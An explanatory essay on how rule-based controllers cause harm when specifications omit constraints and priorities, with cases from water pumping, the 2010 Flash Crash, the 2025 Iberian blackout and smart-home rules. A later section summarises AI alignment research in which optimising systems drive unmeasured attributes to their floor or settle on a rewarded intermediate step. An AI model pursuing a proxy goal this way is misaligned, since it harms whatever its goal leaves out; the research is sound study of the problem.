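# How rule-based controllers cause harm when their specifications leave out priorities

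## What a rule-based controller does and what its specification leaves out

A rule-based controller reads measurements and chooses its actions by fixed if-then rules that people wrote, such as "if the tank is low, start the pump." These controllers run water pumps, disconnect power lines when too much current flows, place orders on stock exchanges and turn down the heating in empty houses. They need no learning and very little computing.

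A rule-based controller's specification states what the controller must do, must never do and must prefer. It may be a long document, or it may exist only as the rules themselves. A controller can fully meet its specification and still do harm because the people who wrote it left out an important limit or never decided which goal comes first. The omission is easiest to find once the few steps that the controller repeats are clear.

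### The cycle

Factories and pumping stations commonly use programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run one loop for as long as they have power. *Execution rules*, documentation from the PLC manufacturer Rockwell Automation, divides the loop into eight steps. Apart from communication and housekeeping, the controller scans its inputs, runs its program on those values, updates its outputs and sleeps until the next cycle is due. *Understanding the PLC scan cycle*, a textbook chapter published by Packt, gives the same order and gives the length of one pass in milliseconds. Because the controller reads all its inputs at the start of a pass and sends its commands at the end, the program works on a snapshot of the inputs. If a valve closes halfway through a pass, the program does not register the change until the next pass.

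The "execute" step is easier to see in EPANET, a water network simulator with its own small rule language. Its manual page *Input keywords* gives three rules for one pump and one tank. Rule 1 stops the pump when the tank level is above 19.1 feet. Rule 2 starts it between 8 am and 6 pm if the level is below 12 feet, and Rule 3 starts it during the rest of the day if the level is below 14 feet. At each check, the simulator tests all three conditions against the clock and the level, and carries out the action of whichever rule matches. At 16 feet no rule matches, so the pump stays as the last rule left it. This gap between the start and stop levels keeps the pump from switching on and off with every small change of level.

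What a rule does depends on small conventions in the software that runs it. EPANET groups OR before AND, so Rule 3 means "(evening or early morning) and level below 14". Most programming languages group AND first, so the same line copied unchanged into one of them would start the pump at 6 pm every day, however full the tank. How often the software checks the conditions also matters. *Water network controls*, the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide to a related simulator called WNTR, warns that the same logic may behave differently as a "rule" and as a simpler "control", because by default the simulator checks rules ten times as often.

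### Choosing among the rules that match

The conditions for several rules are often true at once. When those rules give conflicting commands, such as starting and stopping the same pump, the system needs a way to choose between them, which computer scientists call conflict resolution.

When two EPANET rules conflict, the one with the higher priority number takes precedence. Priority numbers are optional, and a rule without one ranks below every rule that has one. If two rules have equal priority, the one that appears first in the file takes precedence. The current manual for another water-modelling program, DHI's *Extended Rule Based Controls*, describes the same tie-break. The order of the rules in the file can therefore set priorities that the author never considered.

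In a PLC, the last matching rule can take priority instead of the first. When a program updates the same output twice in one pass, the last update counts, according to *Immediate*, a help page from the PLC maker Unitronics. Suppose a file holds two rules without priority numbers, "if the tank is full, pump off" and, below it, "if power is cheap, pump on". At 11 pm, the tank is full and power is cheap, so both rules match. EPANET keeps the pump off because the rule about the full tank comes first. A PLC that executes the rules from top to bottom turns the pump on, because the second command overwrites the first, and water runs into a full tank. An engineer could therefore test the rules in simulation, find that they work, and install them in a PLC that does the opposite.

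CODESYS, a programming environment for PLCs, has an automatic check, *SA0004*, that flags any output a program writes in more than one place, because it is then uncertain which write takes effect. The recommended practice is to compute intermediate results first and assign the output once, at the end of the cycle. This puts the choice on one visible line, but somebody still has to decide what that line should contain.

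Rule languages from artificial intelligence research offer subtler methods, such as specificity, under which the rule with more conditions wins. In an example from the lecture slides of Brachman and Levesque (2005), the rule that a bird cannot fly if it is a penguin overrides the general rule that birds can fly, because it has an extra condition. Specificity handles exceptions well, but it ranks rules by their detail, regardless of what is at stake. "If there is a fire, pump" has one condition, so it would lose to "if power is expensive and the tank is above its minimum, do not pump", which has two.

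Other strategies favour the rule that matches the newest facts, or bar a rule from acting again on facts it has already used, which prevents endless loops. CLIPS, a language for writing rule systems, provides seven strategies. They order rules that have the same "salience", the priority number the author gives each rule. If the strategy leaves a tie, the order is arbitrary, and the programming guide tells authors not to depend on that order. The user's guide adds that it is hard to call any of the seven clearly better without considering the application, and sometimes even then. Covrigaru and Kieras (1987), in *PPS*, counted conflict resolution itself among the causes of "obscure interactions between rules" that made such systems difficult to program.

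Every rule system whose rules can conflict already contains a ranking of those rules. Moving a rule up the list or giving it a larger priority number determines which command reaches the pump, but only among commands that somebody wrote down. If no rule covers a concern, changing the ranking cannot give that concern priority.

### Goals, constraints, priorities and side effects

Water supply illustrates the terms needed to describe such a concern. A *goal* is the quantity or condition that a rule is meant to achieve, such as a low electricity bill. Where power costs less at night, utilities pump at night and use the stored water during the day. Truckee Meadows Water Authority's *The Importance of TMWA's Water Tanks* (2026) describes this as common practice for its tanks, which also hold its emergency storage. West Virginia University's teaching material on reservoirs divides storage by function,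 separating water for fires and other emergencies from water for daily operation. Physically, however, it is all one body of water, and a level gauge shows only the total.

A *constraint* is a limit that must hold whatever the goal. In *TM 5-813-9*, a United States military manual on water supply, the goal is to run the station on as little electricity as possible, and the constraint is to maintain adequate fire storage and pressure. In practice, operators may apply a constraint that isn't written down. TPO Magazine's *Water Distribution Done by the Numbers* (2017) describes an operator named Randall who replaced short runs of large pumps with smaller pumps in off-peak hours. His reservoirs end the week about 10 percent lower, and he refills them at the weekend. He sees no hurry "as long as we have enough storage for fire flow and daily demand". Randall applies that constraint himself, so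 a programmer who automated the pumps from his weekly schedule would copy the goal but omit the constraint.

An *operational priority* is a statement of which goal, load or instruction comes first when not all can be served. The Environmental Finance Center at the University of North Carolina describes a utility, Centerville, that fills its reservoirs at night and gives top priority to public health, fire protection and quality of service. Centerville could save a further $2,600 a month on a different tariff, but under that tariff any pumping in peak hours would bring charges for the following twelve months. The ranking matters because the utility would have to pump during a large fire on a weekday afternoon, even if doing so led to a year of extra charges. A constraint without a priority would not cover every such case. For example, "Keep a fire reserve" doesn't specify whether households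 or hydrants come first when the pump has failed, the tank is down to the reserve and households are still drawing water.

A *side effect* is a change that a controller causes in something its rules do not mention. Night pumping lowers the bill, which is the purpose of the rules, but as a side effect it changes how much water firefighters would have at four in the afternoon.

Companies install process control mainly for economic reasons, according to *Control systems*, technical guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The guidance treats the systems that guard safety limits as separate equipment. The ordinary controller's rules are therefore mostly about cost and output, and its specification tends to state that goal and leave out the rest. This is sensible as long as other equipment really does guard the limits.

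### Specification failure and other failures

A *specification failure* occurs when a system works as specified but causes harm because the specification was wrong or incomplete. Three other kinds of failure can look much the same from outside.

- A broken component: the stirrer in a chemical reactor loses its blades, the contents cool less well and the reaction runs away. The example is HSE's.
- A coding error: the program departs from a correct specification. Errors in software contributed to the accidents with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, records that it massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987.
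- An operator's mistake: nobody fills the vessel of inhibitor, the chemical that is supposed to stop a runaway reaction, and the protective system has nothing to inject. This too comes from HSE, which files it under systematic failures.

*What Went Wrong?*, a collection of accidents in process plants, describes a clear case of specification failure. One site used a water supply whose pressure was normally high enough for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded, and staff made another supply available. An operator shut off the supply by mistake, but water trapped in the line kept the pressure up, so no alarm alerted the staff. The alarm worked as specified, but it was specified to detect low pressure, and its designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

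A safety newsletter from the chemical company ICI describes a computer that controlled a batch reactor. Its programmers had set it to respond to any fault on the plant by leaving all controls as they were and sounding an alarm. Just after catalyst had been added to the reactor, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. Freezing the controls is reasonable when a plant is running steadily, but conditions in a reactor change after catalyst is added, and the cooling has to change with them. The newsletter's author called such cases "faults of analysis" and suspected that they, more than faults in equipment or programs, cause the most serious hazards.

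Random and systematic failures need different remedies. For random breakdowns, HSE recommends redundancy, such as three sensors of which two must agree. Redundancy does not correct a wrong specification. For example, three pressure sensors on that firewater line would all have given the same reading. HSE addresses systematic failures across the whole life of the system, starting with evaluating hazards and writing the specification.

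*What Went Wrong?* opens its chapter on control with a line from HSE's *Out of Control*: "The main cause of control system failure was inadequate specification." This supports the ICI author's suspicion, although "inadequate" covers wrong thresholds as well as missing priorities. Large accidents rarely fit one category. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) reports that few causes of the Texas City refinery explosion were random device failures, and that most of those resulted from poor maintenance procedures. The same paper blames a management culture that ranked process safety below short-term profit. That ranking is also an operational priority, though nobody would have put it in a specification.

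### A water tower with two rules

The following example is invented, and its figures are round so that the arithmetic stays easy. A water tower holds 1,000 m³ and is full at 06:00. The town draws 60 m³ an hour, day and night. The pump delivers 250 m³ an hour, so the tower gains 190 m³ in each hour of pumping. Power is expensive from 06:00 to 22:00 and cheap for the rest of the night. The controller has two rules:

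1. In cheap hours, pump until the tower is full.
2. In expensive hours, keep the pump off unless the volume is at or below 100 m³; then pump until it reaches 150 m³.

The fire service needs 300 m³ in reserve at all times. Neither rule contains that number.

The goal of the rules is cheap power. Rule 2 includes a limit of 100 m³ to keep the tower from running dry. The specification leaves out the fire reserve as a constraint, and it leaves out the operational priority that the reserve comes before the electricity bill. The rules mention volume but not fires, so any effect they have on the water available for firefighting is a side effect.

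No method of conflict resolution would help, because the rules cover different hours and never match at the same time. Swapping or numbering them would not change the pump's behaviour. If the code does what the rules require, a better pump or a code review would not help either.

The lecture notes on system safety at MIT OpenCourseWare define a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the surroundings. A tower holding less than 300 m³ is a hazard in this sense, and the worst-case condition is a large fire. Without a fire, the town has water and a low bill, so its engineers have no reason to review the rules.

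## How a rule with one goal harms what it does not measure

At 06:00 the water tower is full and power has just become expensive, so the pump stops. The town draws 60 m³ an hour, and by 17:40 the volume is down to 300 m³, the minimum the fire service needs. Rule 2 still keeps the pump off because its limit is 100 m³. The volume reaches that limit at 21:00. The pump then runs for 16 minutes, raises the volume to 150 m³ and stops again. When cheap power returns at 22:00, the tower holds about 106 m³. Rule 1 then keeps the pump running. The volume is back at 300 m³ at about 23:00, and the tower is full before 03:00.

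The controller follows both rules throughout, but the town lacks its full fire reserve for more than five hours every evening. At the lowest point, the town has a third of that reserve.

The town saves little this way. If Rule 2 used 300 and 350 instead of 100 and 150, the volume would never drop below the reserve, and the pump would run at the day price for about 63 minutes a day instead of 16. The pump has to deliver that water at some hour anyway, so the town would pay only the difference between the day and night prices on the extra 47 minutes of pumping. Nobody compared that cost with the risk of a fire, because nobody had written the reserve down.

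The controller reads the volume, but its rules compare the reading with only three values (100, 150 and full). Once the pump is off in the daytime, 290 m³ and 900 m³ lead to the same action. In general, a quantity that no rule reads can take any value the physical system allows, and one that a rule reads can vary freely between thresholds. Most such freedom is harmless; for example, no rule reads the temperature in the pump house, but it changes little. But the rules save money by using up stored water, so pursuing that goal depletes the fire reserve, which no rule protects.

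The tower refills every night, but rules of the same kind have set off self-reinforcing changes in a futures market and a power grid.

### The sell program of 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4 percent, fell a further 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions themselves expressed no view on the findings. The edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) starts with the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index.

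At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said such a target is meant to adapt the sale to the market's liquidity, that is, to how much others are ready to trade. The program thus used volume as a proxy for the number of willing buyers. It sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. When the same company had earlier sold on this scale, it combined manual trading with programs that took price, time and volume into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

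The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers resell quickly and hold few contracts for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. As volume rose, the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and added only about 200 to their holdings. The program's formula counted all of these trades as volume, although hardly anyone was buying to keep. By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen to less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

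At that second an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard triggers when a chain of waiting orders would carry the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points in either direction. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executes none. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. According to the regulators, the pause gave some sellers time to withdraw and some buyers time to arrive. The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, though a single episode can't prove it. The safeguard responded to price, which the sell program did not take into account.

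The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or 2,700 a minute, while prices fell. It kept selling as they recovered, and sold the remaining 40,000 in the six minutes to 2:51, or nearly 6,700 a minute. This increase makes sense for a rule that follows volume and ignores price.

People with no connection to the E-mini were also harmed, at least for a few hours. As other traders' systems paused or withdrew, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the close.

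### How volume can feed on itself

A small model shows why the 9 percent rule was a weak brake. Let other people trade V contracts a minute for reasons of their own, and let the program sell S. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands k more times before someone keeps it. Total volume in a minute is then V + S + kS, and the program sells 9 percent of that in the next minute:

next S = 0.09 × (V + (1 + k)S)

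Sales settle where the next S equals the present one, at

S = 0.09V / (1 − 0.09(1 + k))

The outcome depends heavily on k, the amount of reselling. The last column gives the results when the program starts from zero and runs for 20 minutes, the length of the real sale.

| Resales per contract (k) | Sales per minute in the long run | Sales per minute after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10V | 0.10V |
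| 5 | 0.20V | 0.20V |
| 10 | 9V | 1.6V |

Just above k = 10, the formula has no positive solution, and sales grow every minute until the program runs out of contracts. At every level where sales settle, the program accounts for exactly 9 percent of total volume. At k = 10, for example, it sells 9V out of 100V. A supervisor who checked only whether the program met its target would find nothing wrong.

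Nobody has measured k for that afternoon, and the model leaves out factors such as other traders' responses to prices and orders that find no buyer. But heavy reselling did occur. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, said in a speech reported in Euromoney's *Securities trading* that much of the day's volume was "just positions being moved back and forth" within seconds.

### How far the program caused the crash

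CME Group disputed the emphasis on the program as soon as the staff report came out. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's volume, the company pointed out, and in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall the fund accounted for less than 5 percent of sales. More than half of its selling took place while the market was rising. That agrees with the regulators' own figures. (A program tied to the previous minute's volume will also fall below its 9 percent share whenever volume climbs quickly, which may be part of the reason for the 5 percent.)

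The 1.3 percent figure is of little use for judging a crash that lasted a few minutes. The 5 percent figure is better evidence, but it counts every resale as a sale. The regulators' staff looked at investors who trade to change what they hold. They found that between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while the buyers bought only about 50,000. The program's 35,000 contracts were more than the gap of about 30,000. If everyone else had traded exactly as they did, which is a big assumption, the gap would have closed without the program.

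Kirilenko and colleagues examined every regular E-mini trade of that day and the three days before, with the accounts on both sides. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. The firms whose business was buying and reselling within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so a sale of 75,000 was far more than they could carry. A 2014 draft of the study concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The study supports the regulators' account, but it is not an independent check, because the regulators' staff had drawn on its first version, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) circulated within months of the crash, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

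Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, emphasize a different possible cause, a break in the link between markets. Normally, traders known as arbitrageurs buy the E-mini when it is relatively cheap and sell SPY, a fund that follows the same index. This lets a large seller in one market reach buyers in the other. Menkveld reports in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (2017) that prices for the same thing drifted apart across markets seconds before the fall, which he treats as a sign of trouble. If the link had broken, the fund selling E-minis was reaching only the buyers in that market. The two economists call their evidence "suggestive", and arbitrage firms did tell the regulators that they were buying the E-mini and selling SPY as prices fell. A third explanation came in 2015, when the CFTC alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain, had placed large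 orders he never meant to fill and had "directly contributed" to the crash, as Nautilus reported in *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. Yueshen concedes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that nobody yet understands the true cause.

The program seems to have added heavily to the selling in an already weak market, though its exact share is unknown. The case for calling its rule a specification failure doesn't depend on that share. Even if someone else started the crash, the rule had no price limit, so the fund sold at poor prices. Yueshen estimates that this lost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4 to 5.6 percent of the whole sale. At the worst point, the E-mini was offered at more than 1 percent below the bid for SPY, and the program kept selling.

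### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The sell program had one owner and one rule, but in Spain many power plants followed similar rules at once, and voltage got out of control.

An alternating-current grid carries both active and reactive power. Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), does the work. Reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), moves back and forth between equipment and lines without doing work, but it affects voltage. A plant lowers the voltage when it absorbs reactive power and raises it when it supplies reactive power. Long high-voltage lines produce reactive power themselves when they carry little load, so on a sunny day with light loading, something has to absorb it.

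Most renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, according to slides on the blackout by EPRI (2025), an electricity research institute. This rule keeps a plant's reactive power at a constant ratio to its active output. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, explains that when a plant's output falls, it absorbs less reactive power, whether the voltage is low or high. The rule sets reactive power using only the plant's own output, without accounting for grid voltage.

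The following figures are invented. Suppose the wind and solar plants in a region produce 2,000 MW and absorb 0.2 Mvar per megawatt, or 400 Mvar in total. Their owners cut output to 1,500 MW, so absorption drops to 300 Mvar and 100 Mvar is left unabsorbed in the grid. A common approximation of the relative voltage rise is this surplus divided by the short-circuit power, a measure of how firmly the grid holds its voltage at a given point. If the short-circuit power is 10,000 megavolt-amperes, the voltage rises by 1 percent, or 4 kV on a 400 kV line. Suppose this trips the overvoltage protection of a 700 MW plant, which disconnects. The grid then loses that plant's 140 Mvar of absorption too, and the voltage rises by another 5.6 kV, towards the next plant's limit.

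Spain had little room for such swings. ENTSO-E gives an upper limit of 435 kV for normal operation there, against 420 kV in Portugal. Generators were entitled to disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, according to Meyer-Tien, in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, so the margin was 5 kV at best. Overvoltage protection exists to save the plant's equipment, and it does that. Its side effect is to remove a plant that was holding the voltage down at the moment when the voltage is too high. (Data centres that leave the grid to protect their own machines also shift the trouble onto everyone else.)

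On the day of the blackout, 355 MW of generation tripped near Granada at 12:32:57, followed by 727 MW in Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 MW across five provinces one second later. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco, and according to Digital Substation the blackout was complete at 12:33:29. Automatic defence plans in Spain and Portugal disconnected customers as the frequency fell, but they could not stop a collapse driven by overvoltage. Disconnecting customers can make overvoltage worse, because it reduces the load on the lines. ENTSO-E now recommends that defence plans account for rapid voltage changes.

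Even the method that European operators use to classify incidents would not have counted the high voltage in Spain as a violation. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a legal blog's reprint of a passage from the final report on the blackout, explains that the voltage stayed more than 10 percent above nominal for 16 seconds, and the method counts a violation only after 30 seconds.

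The fixed ratio was only one cause of the event. The 49-member panel found "many interacting factors" (ENTSO-E, 2026). Earlier that day, power flows had begun to oscillate, and the measures operators took to dampen the oscillations raised the voltage. Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, had to be switched manually, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected. Some conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than their instructions required.

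Only some of these factors were departures from a specification. The plants on a fixed ratio were working as specified. EPRI notes that Spain had long required them to be capable of voltage control, but that the operator was not due to start using it until late 2025. A power station that does not follow its reactive-power instructions is departing from its specification. The panel found that many protection settings either broke the applicable requirements or did not match what the system needed. The requirement for conventional stations was itself incomplete, because it asked them to follow a reference value for 75 percent of the time and did not specify how quickly they should respond. Better compliance would therefore have helped, but it would have left the fixed ratio and the narrow margin in place.

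WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that plant owners could not supply fault records for some early trips, so the panel could not establish why those units disconnected. Many clocks were also too poorly synchronised to establish the order of events. The physical link between output, absorption and voltage is well established, but how much each factor contributed is less certain.

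### The theory of side effects and omitted attributes

AI researchers have studied the same problem in systems that plan their own actions. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur alongside the intended ones when a system operates in the open world. The paper traces these effects to the system's model of the world, which is always incomplete, whether written by hand or learned by a machine. Its standard example is a self-driving car that its designers tested for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules. The car drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement because its model includes travel time but not splashing.

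The paper classifies side effects by several properties, two of which help explain why the water tower could run for years without complaint. One is whether the side effect stops the system from completing its task. A missing fire reserve doesn't interfere with cheap pumping, and the paper notes that side effects of this kind are typically hard to identify at design time. The other is observability. A robot may detect a scratch it has made on a wall but have no information that scratches are bad. Similarly, the tower's gauge correctly shows 200 m³, but no rule marks that volume as a problem.

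The paper also distinguishes side effects from bad goals. Pumping cheaply is a good goal, and so is avoiding obstacles, which is what the owners of self-driving cars in Boston wanted. But seagulls standing in the road stopped the cars, which lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward and startle the birds.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes a stronger claim about when an incomplete goal must end in harm. It describes the world by L attributes, all of which a person values. The machine's goal includes only J of them, where J < L. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a constraint means that, beyond some point, increasing one attribute reduces another. The machine keeps raising its score on its own goal as far as it can.

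Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its goal includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Ending at the floor may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions for real harm. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any level of loss, a low enough floor guarantees that optimisation ends with at least that much loss.

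Suppose a machine controls two attributes, money saved (a) and water in reserve (b), each measured from a balanced level, with a + b no greater than zero. The person's satisfaction is U = 2 − e^(−a) − e^(−b), so shortages hurt more and more as they deepen. The machine maximises a alone, starting from a = −1 and b = 1, where U is −1.1. Satisfaction rises at first, so early results would look like a success, and at a = 0 it reaches its best possible value, U = 0. The machine then keeps raising a, which forces b down. At a = 1 satisfaction is back to −1.1, and if b cannot fall below −3, the process ends at a = 3 with U at −18.1.

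Hand-written rules easily meet the theory's assumption that the goal never changes, since a rule stays as it is until somebody edits it. The assumption of a trade-off holds for the tower, where each expensive hour without pumping uses up reserve. It fits the Spanish plants less well, because letting the voltage rise did not advance their rule's goal. The harm came from a physical link rather than from competition for a resource. The theory also assumes that more of each attribute is always better, but voltage does damage when it is either too high or too low. Restating the attribute as closeness to 400 kV would fix this, but somebody has to think of doing so.

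The assumption of complete optimisation fails most clearly, because the tower's controller does not look for cheaper ways to pump. It repeats the same cycle every day, and the tower's volume falls to 100 m³ because Rule 2 sets that level. The theorems therefore don't show that a one-goal rule must ruin what it omits, and many simple thermostats have run for decades without doing such harm. The theorems apply better to the people around the controller. If a manager judged only on the electricity bill lowers the pump's starting level a little each year, the manager and the rules together form an optimiser, and the fire reserve is the attribute they omit.

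Optimisation can also magnify errors other than omission. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a goal that includes the right final aim but also gives a small reward for an intermediate step. In its main example, reaching the final aim gives a large reward, but the machine must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. A reward one-twentieth as large for staying at the intermediate step gives a better average, so the machine stays there and never reaches the final aim. This result, too, depends on a machine that searches for the highest score.

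Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the machine to hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain on its own goal is a real gain, but they admit that this is hard to demand for a large and unknown set of attributes. The second is for people to revise the goal at regular intervals, always including what they currently care about most. Their guarantee for this method holds only if, among other conditions, the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The tower meets that condition, since an engineer who reads the evening gauge has until the next afternoon to correct Rule 2. The Spanish operators had 32 seconds between the trip near Granada and the full blackout, too little time to connect the remaining reactors by hand.

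## How rules that work alone cause harm together

Telephone engineers were the first to study how rules that work alone can fail together. Suppose a customer has call waiting, which alerts the customer to a second caller during a conversation, and call forwarding, which sends callers to another number when the line is busy. If a second call arrives while the customer is on the phone, both features apply, and the exchange can either alert the customer or forward the caller. The right choice depends on what the customer wants. Unless somebody has decided in advance, the outcome may depend on which program acts first. Engineers call this the feature interaction problem, and researchers held a series of workshops on it from 1992.

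One feature can also defeat another even when their commands don't conflict. Suppose parents block calls from the home telephone to an expensive chat line. Their son calls a friend whose telephone forwards every call to that chat line. The block checks the number he dialled, which is not on its list, and the friend's telephone forwards the call as its owner asked. Both features meet their specifications, but the son may still reach the chat line.

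A telephone company can test each feature alone, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. Twenty features make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. In the chat-line example, the two features also belong to different customers, so neither household could have tested them together.

A feature is a small group of rules, and the same problem arises wherever several rules act on the same devices or surroundings. A *rule interaction* is behaviour that appears when rules run together but not when any of them runs alone.

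### Five kinds of interaction

Smart homes, where residents write their own rules for lights, locks and heating, provide simple examples. The first four below are based on cases in *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026), and the last is invented.

- Opposite commands to one device: one rule turns the oven on at a set time, and another turns it off when it gets too hot. If the schedule wins, the oven overheats.
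- One action triggering another rule: one rule marks the home as occupied when a sensor in the entrance detects movement. Another unlocks the front door in the daytime as soon as the home counts as occupied. Together they unlock the door for anything that moves in the hallway.
- A loop: one rule heats a cold room, and another opens a window when the room is warm. The open window cools the room, and the heater starts again.
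- Coupling through the physical surroundings: one rule switches off a smart plug in the living room at night, and another turns on a security camera when the residents are away. If the camera draws its power from that plug, an empty home has no surveillance at night.
- Dependence on timing or order: at 22:00 one rule switches the home to night mode, and at 22:00 another locks the front door if the home is in night mode. If the software checks the lock rule first, the door stays unlocked.

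These kinds can combine. Suppose one rule starts a robot vacuum cleaner on a schedule, another marks the home as occupied when the entrance sensor detects movement, and a third unlocks the front door when the home is occupied. If the vacuum drives past the sensor while everyone is out, the door unlocks. The physical link between the rules is the vacuum's route, which isn't in any of them.

Conflict resolution helps mainly when rules give opposite commands. In the camera example, the rules command different devices, so there are no opposite commands to choose between. A resident who read both rules would still have to trace the camera's cable to find the problem.

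Opposite commands can also be intentional. Many people would want the door to unlock when there is smoke, even if another rule locks it when nobody is home. Whether an interaction is harmful therefore depends on what the residents want, as with the second telephone call.

### Two booksellers in a loop

In spring 2011, two booksellers on Amazon offered copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book, for more than a million dollars. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's.

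Each rule makes sense if the competitor's price doesn't change. The lower-priced seller wanted to slightly undercut the competition. Eisen guessed that the higher-priced seller had no copy in stock and planned to buy one from the lower-priced seller if an order came in, which would explain the markup.

Suppose the dearer seller asks $100. The cheaper seller responds with $99.83, and the dearer one then raises its price to $126.84. After another round the dearer price is $160.89. Each round multiplies it by

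0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268

and at one round a day it doubles every

ln 2 / ln 1.268 ≈ 2.9 days.

At that rate, a book that starts at $40 passes $23.7 million, the peak that the real book reached, in eight weeks.

If the product of the two multipliers is above 1, prices grow without limit. The sales of the 2010 sell program can grow out of control for the same reason. If the product is below 1, prices fall towards zero. Two sellers who each undercut the other by 1 percent have a product of 0.98, and their prices halve about every five weeks. Each bookseller knew only its own multiplier, so neither could have found the problem by checking its own rule.

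A price cap in either rule stops the growth of both prices, because each seller sets its price at a fixed multiple of the other's. If the higher-priced seller caps its price at $200, the lower-priced seller's price stops at $199.66. If the lower-priced seller adds the cap instead, the higher-priced seller's price stops at $254.12.

The cap doesn't remove the loop, and both prices still end up depending more on the cap than on the book's value. A cap of $1 million would have stopped the rise just as reliably but done little good. But a seller can set a sensible cap without knowing about the other seller's rule, so constraints are useful against interactions that nobody foresaw.

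### How often smart-home rules interact

Marghalani and colleagues built SHACR, a system that searches a home's rules for conflicts and proposes repairs. They sort conflicts into three classes. In a *logical* conflict, two rules give opposite commands to one device. In a *semantic* conflict, one rule changes something in the room, such as its temperature or light, and the change triggers another rule, as in the heater and window loop. A *physical* conflict arises through a longer chain of devices and connections, like the one from the vacuum cleaner to the front door.

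They tested the system on 70 simulated apartments with 203 rules in total. The rules came from public collections and the documentation of two smart-home platforms, with some adapted to fit. Of these rules, 88 (43 percent) were part of at least one conflict: 38 logical, 31 semantic and 19 physical. Conflicts appeared in 39 of the apartments, even though the apartments averaged only about three rules each.

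The 43 percent figure is weak evidence of how often rules interact in real homes. The researchers chose the rooms, devices and rules, and although they call the mix representative, they give no measurements from occupied homes. The real rate could be higher, because a home with 20 rules has many more pairs of rules than one with three, or lower, because residents presumably notice and fix some of the more annoying conflicts. The test does show that ordinary published rules, each reasonable alone, can produce every class of conflict in small sets.

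SHACR stores each home as a graph, a network whose points are rooms, devices, rules and quantities such as temperature. The most important links record what a device physically affects, for example that switching off a plug cuts power to a camera. A large language model reads the graph for one apartment, lists the rules that conflict and suggests a repair. It may suggest changing a rule's conditions, action or priority but may not delete a rule, and a person must approve every change.

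The most useful experiment gave a language model either the graph or only the text of the rules. With the text alone, the model found 42 of the 88 conflicting rules and raised 14 false alarms. With the graph, it found 70 and raised 20 false alarms. Total errors, counting both missed rules and false alarms, fell from 60 to 38. Since the model was the same in both runs, the improvement came from information about the home that the rules didn't contain.

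The researchers then added seven worked examples to the instructions. The model now found 79 of the 88 rules with the graph, raising no false alarms, and 53 with the text alone. This result is weaker evidence than the first run's because four of the examples target the kinds of false alarm that the first run had produced on the same apartments. Marghalani and colleagues concede that perfect precision is probably optimistic for other homes.

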